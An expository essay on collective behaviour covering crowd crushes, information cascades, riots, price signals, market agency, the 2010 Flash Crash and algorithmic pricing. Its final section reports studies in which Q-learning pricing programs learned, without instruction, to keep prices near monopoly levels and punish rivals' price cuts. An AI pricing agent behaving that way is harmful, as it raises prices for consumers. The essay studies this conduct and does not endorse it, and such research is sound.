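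Groups of hundreds of people began to drift together in slow loops, each lasting about 18 seconds. Clockwise and anticlockwise loops were equally common. No music or signal set the rhythm, and 18 seconds is much longer than a person takes to step or sway.

Gu and colleagues explained the loops with two equations, in which a prime marks a rate of change:

v′ = −γv + p − ku

p′ = −γₚp + γₚβv − α(p × v) × p

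The first equation is for the crowd's velocity, v. Drag (γ) slows the crowd, and p is the push it gets from people's contact with the ground. Packed bodies and walls act like a spring of stiffness k, which pulls the crowd back once it has moved a distance u. The second equation is for the push, which fades by itself (γₚ), but movement in any direction strengthens the push in that direction (β), which is positive feedback. The last term (α) turns the push away from the direction of movement.

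If β is small, drag and the spring bring the crowd to rest. Above a critical value of β, movement sustains the push. The push keeps turning away from the direction of movement and the movement keeps following it, so the crowd moves in a loop, clockwise or anticlockwise by chance.

The model predicts faster loops in a narrower space. After the opening, a security team split the crowd in two, with each half 9 or 10 metres across instead of 23, and both halves oscillated faster. The frequency was inversely proportional to the width, so a loop that takes 18 seconds in the full square would take about 8 in a space 10 metres wide.

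The equations treat the crowd as a single material and assume nothing about how individuals behave. This makes them useful for prediction, but they do not provide a local rule like the one for walkers in a corridor. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) notes that the causes of such rotations remain unclear and looks for them in the mechanics of bodies in contact rather than in panic.

### Why a crush can look like panic or malice

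A crush at the 2010 Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, Germany, killed 21 people (Physics Today, *Dense crowds follow their own rules*). Gu and colleagues analysed video from the start of the disaster and found the same looping motion at about eight people per square metre. A group of several hundred people weighs more than ten tonnes. If it drifts a few metres towards a wall, neither the people next to the wall nor anyone inside the group can hold it back.

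In Pamplona, the researchers saw no sign of people actively pushing once the crowd was dense. People tried to protect themselves instead. But at the entrances, hundreds of latecomers were still pressing forward to get into the square for the festival, and probably none of them could tell what the extra pressure did to people in the middle.

Something similar happened on a larger scale near Mecca in 2006, during the Hajj pilgrimage. Video showed the crowd changing suddenly from stop-and-go waves to irregular movement that threw people in all directions. According to *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (2013), some people stumbled and were trampled by those behind, who could not stop because the crowd was carrying them forward.

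A video of a crowd crush shows people shoving their neighbours and walking over the fallen. Perhaps none of them chose to push hard, because each may have been pushed from behind. Viewers may still see the person behind as the attacker, because that person always seems to move first. Heider and Simmel's viewers made the same judgement about moving shapes, taking whichever moved first to be the attacker.

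The people in the Pamplona crowd were celebrating, not frightened, when the oscillations began, so panic is not needed to start them. People may well become terrified later, and fear could make things worse, but density matters more than mood for prevention. Gu and colleagues propose watching live video for the oscillation, which is detectable while people are still moving by less than the width of a body.

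### How copying starts a cascade

People in crowds can also act alike without touching, because they copy one another's choices. An information cascade is a run of identical choices in which people rationally copy earlier choosers and ignore their own information. Economists developed the theory in two 1992 papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

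Suppose one of two new restaurants, A and B, is better, with equal odds for each. People choose between them one at a time. Each person has a private hint, such as a friend's opinion, that is right 70% of the time, and can see earlier people's choices but not their hints. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own hint.

The first person chooses the restaurant their hint favors. The second person also follows their own hint, even when it disagrees with the first choice and the two hints cancel out. The first two choices therefore reveal the first two hints.

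Now suppose that the first two people chose A and the third person's hint favours B. Each hint for A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and the hint for B divides them by the same amount. The odds are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, which is a 70% chance that A is better. The third person should therefore choose A despite the hint, and would also choose A if the hint favoured it. Since the third person would choose A either way, the fourth learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the third, as is everyone after them.

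| Hints of the first two people | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | Everyone chooses the better restaurant |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | Everyone chooses the worse restaurant |
| One right, one wrong | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 | The third person starts afresh |

A cascade starts after the first two choices with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. If it doesn't, the next two people face the same situation, so the chance that a cascade has started within ten choices is about 99%. About 16% of cascades (0.09/0.58) are wrong.

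Copying still makes sense for each person, since someone who relied only on their own hint would be wrong 30% of the time. The group does badly only compared with how it would do if its members pooled their hints. If 100 people went with the majority of their hints, they would be right more than 99.99% of the time. A full restaurant next to an empty one may reflect only the first two customers' hints, even though it looks as if everyone inside had judged it to be better.

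Honeybee scouts also recruit one another, but they inspect a site before dancing for it, so each new supporter adds evidence. In the restaurant example, people copy the choice they see without adding any evidence of their own.

### Cascades in the laboratory

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in 1997. They used two urns, one with two light marbles and one dark, the other with two dark and one light. They chose an urn at random without revealing which. Six people then took turns drawing a marble privately, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from. Anderson and Holt paid them for correct guesses. A single draw points to the correct urn two times in three, so the calculation above predicts that 20% of cascades will be wrong.

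Cascades formed in roughly 70% of the rounds in which the early draws made them possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. Many participants therefore went against their own draw when earlier announcements outweighed it. This doesn't show that they calculated probabilities, because with urns this symmetrical, they would make the same choice by counting the announcements on each side and adding their own draw.

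Cascades also depend on how people are rewarded. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment with different rewards. Substantial cascades formed when people earned money for agreeing with others. Cascades were less common when everyone's pay depended on whether the majority was right, because people then had a reason to reveal their own draws to those who chose after them.

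A cascade is easy to break because it rests on little evidence. If the third person in the restaurant queue says aloud that their hint favoured B, the public evidence for A shrinks from two hints to one. The next person with a hint for B then finds the evidence balanced and follows that hint. Someone known to be better informed can have the same effect without saying anything. Suppose a food critic is right 90% of the time and has a hint for B. The critic's odds of 9 to 1 for B outweigh the odds of about 5.4 to 1 for A from the first two choices, so the critic goes to B. The public odds now favour B only slightly, so the next person follows their own hint.

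Mistakes and stubbornness can also break a cascade. In laboratory runs of 20 or 40 choices, cascades often collapsed when somebody went against them, and later formed again. When the new cascade favoured a different answer, the change was more often from wrong to right than the reverse. So the theory's permanent cascades are an idealisation, and groups of real people recover from some errors because not everyone copies when it would be rational to. The restaurant example also assumes that A costs the same however many people choose it, whereas in a market the price would adjust.

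### Crowds with aims in common

A cascade or a crush can happen without anyone in the crowd wanting the result, but members of some crowds do share aims. A riot in Bristol provided some of the best-known evidence. On 2 April 1980, police raided a café in St Pauls, a poor and ethnically mixed district of the city. A crowd attacked them, and the police withdrew for several hours. In a 1984 study of the riot, the psychologist Stephen Reicher found that the violence was selective. People attacked the police, police cars, banks and shops owned by outsiders, but mostly left homes and local people's shops alone. They drove the police out of St Pauls but did not chase them much further.

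When somebody threw stones at the police during the St Pauls riot, others joined in, but when somebody broke the window of a bus, bystanders disapproved and nobody followed. This fits badly with Le Bon's theory of contagion, which implies that any dramatic act should have spread. Reicher argued that people were acting as members of the St Pauls community, and used this shared identity to judge who the enemy was and what was unacceptable.

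Much of Reicher's evidence came from people who had been there and had reasons to describe the riot as principled. The choice of targets alone would also fit Allport's view, since many residents probably had their own grievances against the police. The reaction to the broken bus window is stronger evidence for Reicher's view, because it suggests that people held one another to a common standard. *The evolving normative dimensions of "riot"* describes a later version of his theory, in which seeing themselves as part of a group enables people to act together and also limits what they do.

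Some people join riots for reasons other than shared identity. Interviews with 68 participants about the August 2011 riots in England suggested that the disorder spread in two ways. Some people joined because they identified with those who had already rioted. Others joined because the earlier riots had shown them that the police, a common enemy, were vulnerable.

In emergencies, feeling united with others seems to encourage people to help. John Drury, Chris Cocking and Reicher interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies for a study published in 2009. Survivors who had felt strongly united with the people around them described a greater sense of shared fate, and they linked this feeling to helping strangers. The sample was small, and the interviews took place after the events, so some survivors may have felt united because others had helped them. But the accounts are hard to reconcile with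 the idea that danger makes crowds selfish.

### Whether shared aims make a crowd an agent

The customers who fill restaurant A act alike, but they are not acting together. People do act together when they form a line to pass an injured stranger out of a damaged building, since each does a part because the others are doing theirs. If someone has to leave, the people on either side can move closer together and carry on. Unlike drivers in a traffic jam or walkers who collide, they keep working toward a shared goal when circumstances change.

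This flexibility would be better evidence of a group agent if it occurred in ants. Ants can carry a load together without any of them knowing how the group could free it if it got stuck, so if the group reliably found new ways to reach its goal, the ants' own aims could not fully explain its success. In the rescue line, everyone knows that the injured person has to get out and can see the gap. Their own beliefs and desires, including what they expect of one another, are enough to explain why they close it.

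Saying that the St Pauls crowd wanted the police out of the district helps predict whom it would attack and where it would stop, so Dennett's intentional stance has some use here. But one can make the same predictions by attributing that aim to the people in the crowd. For the crowd itself to be an agent on List and Pettit's conditions, something at the group level would have to represent the situation and set the aim, as a company's accounts and targets do. Reicher's findings do not require anything comparable in the crowd. If most people in St Pauls had decided that they had done enough, no standing decision would have preserved the aim.

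Le Bon counted juries and parliaments among his crowds because he thought they reached decisions that each member would reject alone. He attributed this to suggestion, but a voting procedure can sometimes produce the same result even when every member thinks clearly. A protest that elects a committee and agrees to follow its decisions could likewise keep to a plan that many of the marchers would not have chosen.

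## Markets and prices

Unlike a protest with an elected committee, a market has no body that can keep a plan, and most of the people in it are strangers who want different things. Yet when a mine closes on one continent, manufacturers on another start using less of its metal, often without having heard of the mine. Economists have tried to explain such adjustments since Adam Smith, and some people treat the market itself as something that knows, wants and reacts.

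### Knowledge that nobody has as a whole

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected to central planning because a planner cannot know many useful facts about particular times and places, such as that a ship is about to sail half empty or that a machine is standing idle. These facts rarely reach a central office, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter. The people on the spot know them, but don't know what is happening elsewhere.

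Prices can make up for this. If a source of tin dries up, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers then use less tin or switch to a substitute, without needing to know why the price rose. Demand for the substitute pushes up its price too, so its users also economise, and so on. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network, and its users to engineers watching a few dials. He wrote that the whole acts as one market because people's "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap".

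Hayek did not claim that these adjustments were perfect. One limit is that most goods have no market that sets their future prices. A manufacturer can respond to today's price of tin, but somebody deciding whether to open a mine needs to know the price in ten years. The economist Arrow (1986) pointed out that each decision-maker then has to forecast prices. This is far more demanding than responding to known prices, and it undermines what Hayek admired about the price system, which is how little each person needs to know.

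Prices also reflect only wants that people can pay for. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen reported that some food left the Ethiopian province of Wollo during the famine of 1973. Farmers whose crops failed lost their income along with their food, so they could not bid up the price of grain. Traders who sell where the price is highest bring grain to a town with a poor harvest if its people have money. If they don't, the same rule may lead traders to take grain away from hungry people.

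### Share prices after the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after launch on 28 January 1986. Four companies had major roles in the shuttle programme. Rockwell built the shuttle and its main engines, Lockheed managed ground support, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank and Morton Thiokol made the booster rockets. More than four months later, a presidential commission blamed seals in Thiokol's boosters that lost their resilience in the cold.

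Investors seem to have reached the same conclusion that day. Maloney and Mulherin (2003) reconstructed the trading minute by minute in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*. The explosion happened at 11:39 a.m., and the news reached the financial wires at 11:47. Five minutes later, so many people wanted to sell Thiokol shares that the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in them. The other three companies' shares also dropped sharply at first but largely recovered, ending the day between 2% and 3.3% down, while Thiokol's lost nearly 12%.

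Thiokol fell furthest and depended most on the shuttle. NASA accounted for about 18% of its sales, compared with 9% to 12% for the others, but Maloney and Mulherin calculated that this would explain a fall of only about 4.5%. The journalist James Surowiecki, who had retold the story in a book, noted in the comments on the Crooked Timber blog post *Crowds and market caps* (2005) that Thiokol was a small conglomerate that also made airbags, salt and chemicals, so it did not depend only on rockets.

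The fall reduced Thiokol's market value by about $200 million, close to Maloney and Mulherin's estimate of what the accident eventually cost the company. This match deserves limited weight, because about $150 million of their estimate is the profit they assumed Thiokol would have made on a later contract, for which it stopped bidding.

Nobody has established how the information reached the market. Thiokol engineers had recommended postponing the launch because of the cold, but Maloney and Mulherin found no recorded sales by company insiders that day, though junior staff did not have to report their trades. The gains also appear to have been small. Everyone who sold Thiokol shares between the explosion and the trading suspension avoided a combined loss of about $114,000, and buying the other three companies' shares as they fell would have earned about $24,000 by the end of the day.

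Maloney and Mulherin took the case as support for Hayek, since the market had combined scattered knowledge. But this is only one example, though a striking one, and the researchers knew the answer before they looked. A blind guess among the four suspects would have been right a quarter of the time. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* also reports that the market picked out Thiokol, but says it did so within days.

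### Traders that bid at random

In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls how he came to doubt that a market needs fairly sensible traders to reach a sensible result. He was teaching a course on computerised trading at Carnegie Mellon University, and his students wanted to pit their programs against one of his. He and Dan Gode wrote a one-line strategy that chose prices at random. A market full of these traders did about as well as one full of students. The two economists spent months looking for a bug that would explain this. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

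The market was a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an asking price. Gode and Sunder gave each buyer a private value, which was what an item was worth to that buyer, and each seller a private cost. Buyers bid a random amount between zero and their value, and sellers asked for a random amount between their cost and a fixed maximum. The traders had no memory and did not try to maximise anything, but these limits meant they could never trade at a loss.

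A small auction shows how this works. Two buyers value an item at $10 and $6, two sellers have costs of $2 and $8, and no price may exceed $12. Each trader wants to trade one item. The highest possible total gain is $8, when the $10 buyer trades with the $2 seller. One random run might go like this:

| Step | Random offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The $8 seller asks for $11 | Lowest asking price is $11 |
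| 2 | The $6 buyer bids $3 | Highest bid is $3 |
| 3 | The $2 seller asks for $7 | Lowest asking price is now $7 |
| 4 | The $10 buyer bids $5 | Highest bid is now $5 |
| 5 | The $10 buyer bids $9 | Trade at the $7 asking price |

The buyer gains $3 and the seller $5, which adds up to the full $8. The two traders left over can never trade, because one will not pay more than $6 and the other will not take less than $8. The price also lies between $6 and $8, as economic theory predicts, although nobody was aiming for that range.

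The result could have been worse. If the $2 seller had asked for less than $3 in step 3, the $6 buyer would have got the item, for a gain of only $4. The other two traders might then have made a deal worth another $2. That would have brought the total gain to $6, or 75% of the maximum, even though more people had traded.

Economists call this percentage the market's efficiency. Duffy (2004), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, gives the averages from Gode and Sunder's 1993 paper, which also tested random traders that were free to make losses:

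| Traders | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 78.3% |
| Random, no losses allowed | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

### How much the auction rules explain

Sunder attributes most of this efficiency to the rules of the auction. The most important are that traders must honour their offers and that the highest bid wins. Suppose one item costs its seller nothing and goes to the highest of several random bids. One buyer values it at $10, and a large crowd of others all value it at the same lower amount. The crowd's highest bid will be very close to that amount.

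If the others value the item at $1, they outbid the $10 buyer only 10% of the time, and each such sale wastes $9, so the average loss is 90 cents. If they value it at $9, they win 90% of the time but waste only $1, so the average loss is again 90 cents. The worst case is $5, where half the sales waste $5 and the average loss is $2.50. Buyers who would waste a lot seldom win, so efficiency never falls below 75%, and this doesn't require any bidder to weigh the odds.

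Without a price system, handing out the item at random could bring efficiency close to zero. In Sunder's model, letting sellers as well as buyers name prices raises the minimum efficiency from 75% to 81% if traders can keep making offers. With a single round of offers, the minimum is only 50%, because a random bid often falls short of a random asking price even when both sides could gain from a trade.

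But the 1993 figures also show how much depends on the ban on losses, and researchers dispute whether that ban is part of the market. Gode and Sunder called it market discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat reply in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that an auction house can stop people from bidding money they don't have, but can't stop them from paying more than an item is worth to them, because it doesn't know that value. Refusing a bad deal is therefore up to the traders. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* similarly concludes that the random traders are more rational than economists had believed, because they never make a trade that leaves them worse off.

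This objection seems right, and it brings the result closer to Hayek's argument. A bid that never exceeds the buyer's value reveals a little of that buyer's private knowledge, even when the bid is otherwise random, and the auction's rules make good use of this knowledge without creating it.

The rules explain much less about prices. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the standard deviation of prices within a typical trading period was 8.53 with random traders but only 1.70 with people who had some practice. It was 1.74 with simulated traders that learned from recent offers which prices others would accept. Random traders' prices do become steadier towards the end of a period, mainly because buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade early, which leaves the remaining traders a narrower range of prices to choose from.

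In an experiment that Duffy describes, Brewer and colleagues (2002) removed that effect by replacing each item as soon as somebody had traded it, so that supply and demand never ran down. The random traders' prices then wandered without settling, while people in the same market still converged on a steady price and found a new one when conditions changed.

Random traders can also miss the right price on average. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, argued that Gode and Sunder's prices were right because their supply and demand happened to be roughly symmetrical. Suppose instead that every seller has a cost of $5 and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should push the price down to $5, but random sellers ask for anything from $5 upwards, so their average price is too high. The market may still be perfectly efficient, since it makes no difference which seller a buyer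 deals with. Cliff and Bruten gave their own traders a simple form of learning. Each adjusted its profit margin after seeing others' offers and deals, and their prices came much closer to those of human traders.

Some successful strategies depend on other traders to set sensible prices. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, describes a program that won a trading tournament at the Santa Fe Institute by waiting until bids and asking prices were close together, then taking the deal. It did badly among copies of itself because they all waited for another trader to make the offers.

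The auction rules produce most of the efficiency in these simple markets once traders refuse to lose money, but steady and accurate prices require traders who learn. Random traders know only their own values and costs, so no auction rule could have led them to mark down Thiokol's shares.

### Whether a market has preferences

People say that the market wants lower interest rates or prefers one candidate to another. Economists treat an individual's preferences as a ranking of the available options that explains what the person chooses. When everybody in a market has such a ranking, their total purchases often don't reflect any combined ranking, even if there are only two people.

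Imagine two shoppers who each spend $12 a week on apples and bread. One wants six apples before anything else and spends the rest on bread. The other wants six loaves first and spends the rest on apples. Only the prices change from one week to the next:

| | Week 1: apples $2, loaves $1 | Week 2: apples $1, loaves $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple lover | 6 apples | 6 apples, 3 loaves |
| Bread lover | 3 apples, 6 loaves | 6 loaves |
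| Together | 9 apples, 6 loaves | 6 apples, 9 loaves |

In week 1, the pair spent $24 on nine apples and six loaves, though they could have bought week 2's basket for $21. In week 2, they spent $24 on that second basket, though week 1's would have cost them $21. A single shopper who did this would be inconsistent, preferring the first basket in week 1 and the second in week 2. Yet each of the two real shoppers is consistent. Their combined choice changed because prices changed which of them could afford more. Cheap apples make the apple lover better off, and cheap bread does the same for the bread lover.

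Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the early 1970s that even if every consumer is fully rational, total demand can respond to prices in almost any way, provided there are at least as many consumers as goods. Rationality guarantees little more than that doubling all prices, including wages, leaves demand unchanged and that people's planned purchases are worth as much as what they have to sell. An economy may therefore have several possible sets of equilibrium prices, or its prices may keep circling without reaching equilibrium. The incomes and tastes in a particular country may rule out the stranger patterns, but a claim that a market has preferences needs evidence about that market beyond the rationality of its members.

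Many economic models contain a "representative individual", whose choices stand for those of a whole country. In "Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?" (1992), the economist Alan Kirman argued that economists should abandon this practice. Even if the representative's choices match total demand today, he argued, the representative may respond to a new tax quite differently from the population. The representative may also prefer one policy to another when every actual person prefers the reverse.

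In the essay "Why Subagents?" (2019), on the web forum LessWrong, John Wentworth argued that a market can be unexploitable without having a single utility function, a score for how good each outcome is. He was replying to a standard argument in decision theory. Somebody who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up back where they started, but poorer. According to the argument, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way must act as if it were maximising a single utility function. Markets are hard to exploit, because traders quickly take any free money, so the argument seems to imply that markets rank outcomes too.

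The two shoppers illustrate his point. Suppose that in week 1 a dealer offers them three loaves for three apples, hoping to reverse the swap later for a fee. The apple lover refuses to give up any of the six apples, and the bread lover has enough bread and wants the apples. In week 2, they would refuse the opposite swap for similar reasons. Their total purchases look inconsistent, but the dealer has to trade with each shopper separately, and neither will accept a loss.

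In Wentworth's account, a group like this has an incomplete ranking of possible arrangements. It moves to a new arrangement if somebody gains and nobody loses, and otherwise stays where it is, so the outcome depends on where it started. In 2023, Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such groups may not stay that way, because members could all expect to gain from agreeing in advance that each will sometimes give way. Enough of these agreements would make the group act more like the maximiser of a single utility function. How far a real market moves towards this depends on which contracts its members can write and enforce. Being hard to exploit is a weak sign of agency, since it is also true of a stone.

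### Whether looser criteria would make a market an agent

Defenders of the idea that markets are agents can give up on a single ranking and judge markets by how they respond to disturbance, as one might judge an unfamiliar animal. They might ask whether a market persists, whether its past affects its future behaviour, whether it responds differently to different interventions and whether it recovers. Markets do well on these tests. When a government caps the price of bread, queues form, quality drops and some customers secretly pay bakers extra. When it bans a trade, smugglers take over. When a currency collapses, people trade in foreign money or goods.

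Anyone who plans a price cap should expect these responses, but a market doesn't need a purpose of its own to produce them. A dammed river also keeps flowing, and may find another channel depending on where the dam stands. The responses to a price cap are more varied than a river's because people who still want to buy or sell bread look for ways round the cap.

It is also unclear what goal the market would have. If the goal is to get bread to those who will pay most, a queue defeats it by favouring people with time to spare. If the goal is only for exchange to continue in some form, almost nothing would count as failure. A thermostat has a set temperature and corrects departures from it. When buyers want more tin than is for sale, the price rises and demand falls, which is the same kind of negative feedback. But if tastes change, the price moves to a new level and stays there, and nothing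 in the market acts to restore the old one. Markets therefore meet the looser criteria but not List and Pettit's conditions, since no state of the market specifies how things should be.

### Why changing prices weaken herding

Investors have a reputation for following the herd. The cascade in the restaurant example assumed a fixed price, but in 1998 Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky showed what happens when the price adjusts.

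Suppose that a share will turn out to be worth either $1 or nothing, with equal odds, and that each trader has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. A dealer sets the price at the share's expected value, given all the trades so far. The price starts at 50 cents, then rises to 70 cents after one purchase and about 84 cents after a second. A third trader has a hint that the share is worthless, which cancels out one of the first two hints, so this trader values the share at 70 cents. In the restaurant queue, the third person would have followed the other two, but here the trader should sell, because the price is 84 cents. The sale reveals the third trader's hint and the price drops back to 70 cents, so no cascade starts.

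Herding becomes possible again if traders know something that the dealer does not. Avery and Zemsky considered a dealer who is unsure whether there has been any news. The dealer may mistake a run of purchases for ordinary trading and raise the price too little. A trader who knows that there is news will infer more from the same purchases, and may buy despite a bad hint because the share still looks cheap.

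In a 2014 paper, Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino used this idea to look for herding in real trades. They fitted such a model to trading in Ashland Inc., a company on the New York Stock Exchange, during 1995. On days with news, an average of 2% of informed traders bought against their own information and 4% sold against it. Herding was concentrated on particular days. On 7% of the days with news, at least a tenth of informed traders joined a buying herd, and on 11% at least a tenth joined a selling one. They estimated that herding distorted the price by an average of 4% of the share's expected value. These estimates come from a single share, and they depend on the model because nobody can observe a trader's private information directly.

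Investors can also follow prices instead of one another's trades. Duffy describes laboratory markets for an asset that pays a dividend in each of a fixed number of periods, so its value falls steadily as fewer dividends remain. Inexperienced people typically pushed the price far above that value before it crashed. Duffy and Utku Ünver reproduced such bubbles with simulated traders only slightly more sophisticated than random ones. Their offers combined a random amount with the previous period's average price, so a high price in one period led to high offers in the next. Prices can weaken cascades, but they can also create positive feedback when traders use them to predict what others will pay.

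### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

Prices had been falling all day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against further falls in the shares it owned. The program set its rate of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

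At first, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions for long, bought many of the contracts. At about 2:41, they began to sell these contracts, largely to one another because few other buyers were left. The same contracts changed hands repeatedly, which raised the trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. If 10,000 contracts had traded in the previous minute, it would try to sell about 900 in the next. If firms passing contracts back and forth doubled the volume, it would try to sell about 1,800.

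The price of the futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. By then, the disruption had spread to individual shares, where many firms' systems had paused or withdrawn their offers. For some orders, the only offers left were token ones that dealers post without expecting anyone to accept them. A few shares of large companies sold for a cent, and others for $100,000. By about 3 p.m., most prices were back near their earlier levels.

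Selling in proportion to volume is normally a cautious rule, because high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers. Here, though, much of the volume came from firms trying to sell the same contracts. Army ants in a mill make a similar mistake when they follow a trail their own laps have strengthened. The high-frequency traders also kept to their rules. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every trade in the futures, later reported that these firms did not change how they traded when prices fell.

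The report's account of the cause remains open to dispute. The exchange objected to the emphasis on the fund's program, and in 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to charges that included placing large orders he intended to cancel. Prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the imbalance that day. But a single culprit would not explain why a few minutes of selling could move prices so far. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010) suggests a more general weakness. When prices jump about, dealers protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Each trade then moves the price further, which gives dealers a reason to widen the gap again.

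The five-second pause was a safeguard that people had designed in advance. Shares in sound companies had been selling for a cent, and prices recovered because traders saw a bargain, not because anyone in the market set out to correct them.

### When commentators describe prices as agents

Market reports often describe an index as climbing, fighting back or struggling to hold on to its gains. "Metaphors and the Market" (2007), by the psychologist Michael Morris and colleagues, distinguishes such agent metaphors from object metaphors, in which a price drops like a stone or bounces back. In one experiment, investors who read commentary describing a price trend with agent metaphors were more likely to expect the trend to continue than those who read object metaphors or plain descriptions.

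A climber who has been going up all morning probably means to reach the top, so describing a share price as climbing suggests that it also has a goal that will keep it moving. The price has no such goal, and its past movements are a poor guide to what it will do tomorrow. The experiment measured people's expectations but not how much money they would have risked on them.

Morris and colleagues also found, in published commentary and in the laboratory, that people used more agent metaphors for rising prices than for falling ones, especially when the rise was steady. Heider and Simmel's viewers had likewise relied on how the triangles moved to decide which one was chasing the other.

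## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

Two shops that sell similar goods would both earn more if both charged high prices, but either can gain for a while by undercutting the other. They can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the other to answer a price cut with one of its own. Economists call this tacit collusion, though customers may suspect a cartel, whose members have agreed not to compete. People find tacit collusion hard to sustain, especially in markets with more than two or three sellers, and many firms now leave their pricing to software.

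### Two programs with no instruction to cooperate

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each product cost 1 to make. Customers bought one of the two products or neither, and a lower price attracted some of the rival's customers but not all. In every round, each program chose one of 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. If both firms charged the competitive price of about 1.47, neither could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about 1.92.

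The programs used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation, here the two prices from the previous round, and a column for every price it could charge next. That makes 225 rows and 3,375 entries. An entry, Q(s, a), estimates how much the program will earn from now on if it charges price a in situation s. After each round, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

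new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit from the round, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the row for that situation. The learning rate α determines how far one round can change an entry, and δ determines how much future profits count. Calvano and colleagues mostly studied α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. If an entry is 6.00, the program earns 0.32 and the best entry in the new row is 6.20, the new value is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03, so the estimated value of that price has risen slightly.

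A program that always chose the highest entry would never try the other prices, so at first both programs chose at random. The chance of a random choice then shrank steadily towards zero. A session ended when, for both programs, the price with the highest entry in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

The researchers measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

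The profit gain is 0% if the firms earn what they would at competitive prices and 100% if they earn as much as a perfect cartel. In this market, each firm earns about 0.223 per round at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. The profit gain averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions, so firms earned about 0.32 per round on average. It was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate except through their prices.

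### What happens after a forced price cut

The programs might have charged high prices because they had learned to collude, or because they had failed to learn that undercutting was profitable. To distinguish between these explanations, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, then forced one program to cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round. That program then went back to following its table, while the other followed its own table throughout.

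The other program cut its price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back to their old level, usually within five to seven rounds. A typical case might look like this, with profits worked out from the model's demand formula:

| Round | Price of the program forced to cut | Price of the other program | Profit of the program forced to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
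| Forced cut | 1.62 | 1.78 | 0.36 |
| Next round | about 1.55 | about 1.54 | 0.25 |

The forced price cut earned the program about 0.03 extra, but the program lost about 0.07 in the next round alone. In more than 95% of cases, the cut reduced the program's long-run profit.

Two further experiments supported the idea that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. Programs without memory of past prices, which cannot react to a cut, earned only a little more than competitive profits. So did short-sighted programs, whose profit gain fell to 16% when δ was 0.35. Up to 12 percentage points of that gain could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one.

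Calvano and colleagues also tried forcing smaller price cuts. In the next round, both programs set prices below the forced price. They argued that this makes sense as punishment but would be odd if prices were merely drifting back to their earlier level.

### A learned strategy or an artefact of learning

Some economists reserve the word "collusion" for schemes of reward and punishment, so they need to know whether high prices come from a threat of retaliation or from a failure to experiment. Others use it for any outcome with prices above the competitive level. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes Abada and colleagues' argument that consumers suffer from high prices, whatever produces them. That is true, but the two causes may call for different remedies.

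Several researchers have argued that the high prices result from slow or incomplete learning. Abada and Lambin (2023) traced them to the way the programs explore, since a program may stop trying low prices before it has learned what they would earn. John Asker and colleagues tested this with short-sighted programs. Prices fell to the competitive level when the programs also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged, using what those prices would have earned.

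Arnoud den Boer and colleagues criticised the forced price cut as a test. They showed that programs can respond to a cut, return to high prices and make the cut unprofitable even if their strategies contain no punishment scheme and are not the best replies to each other. A proper test would have to check every way a program could deviate, not only a one-round cut. They checked every deviation for a market with two possible prices.

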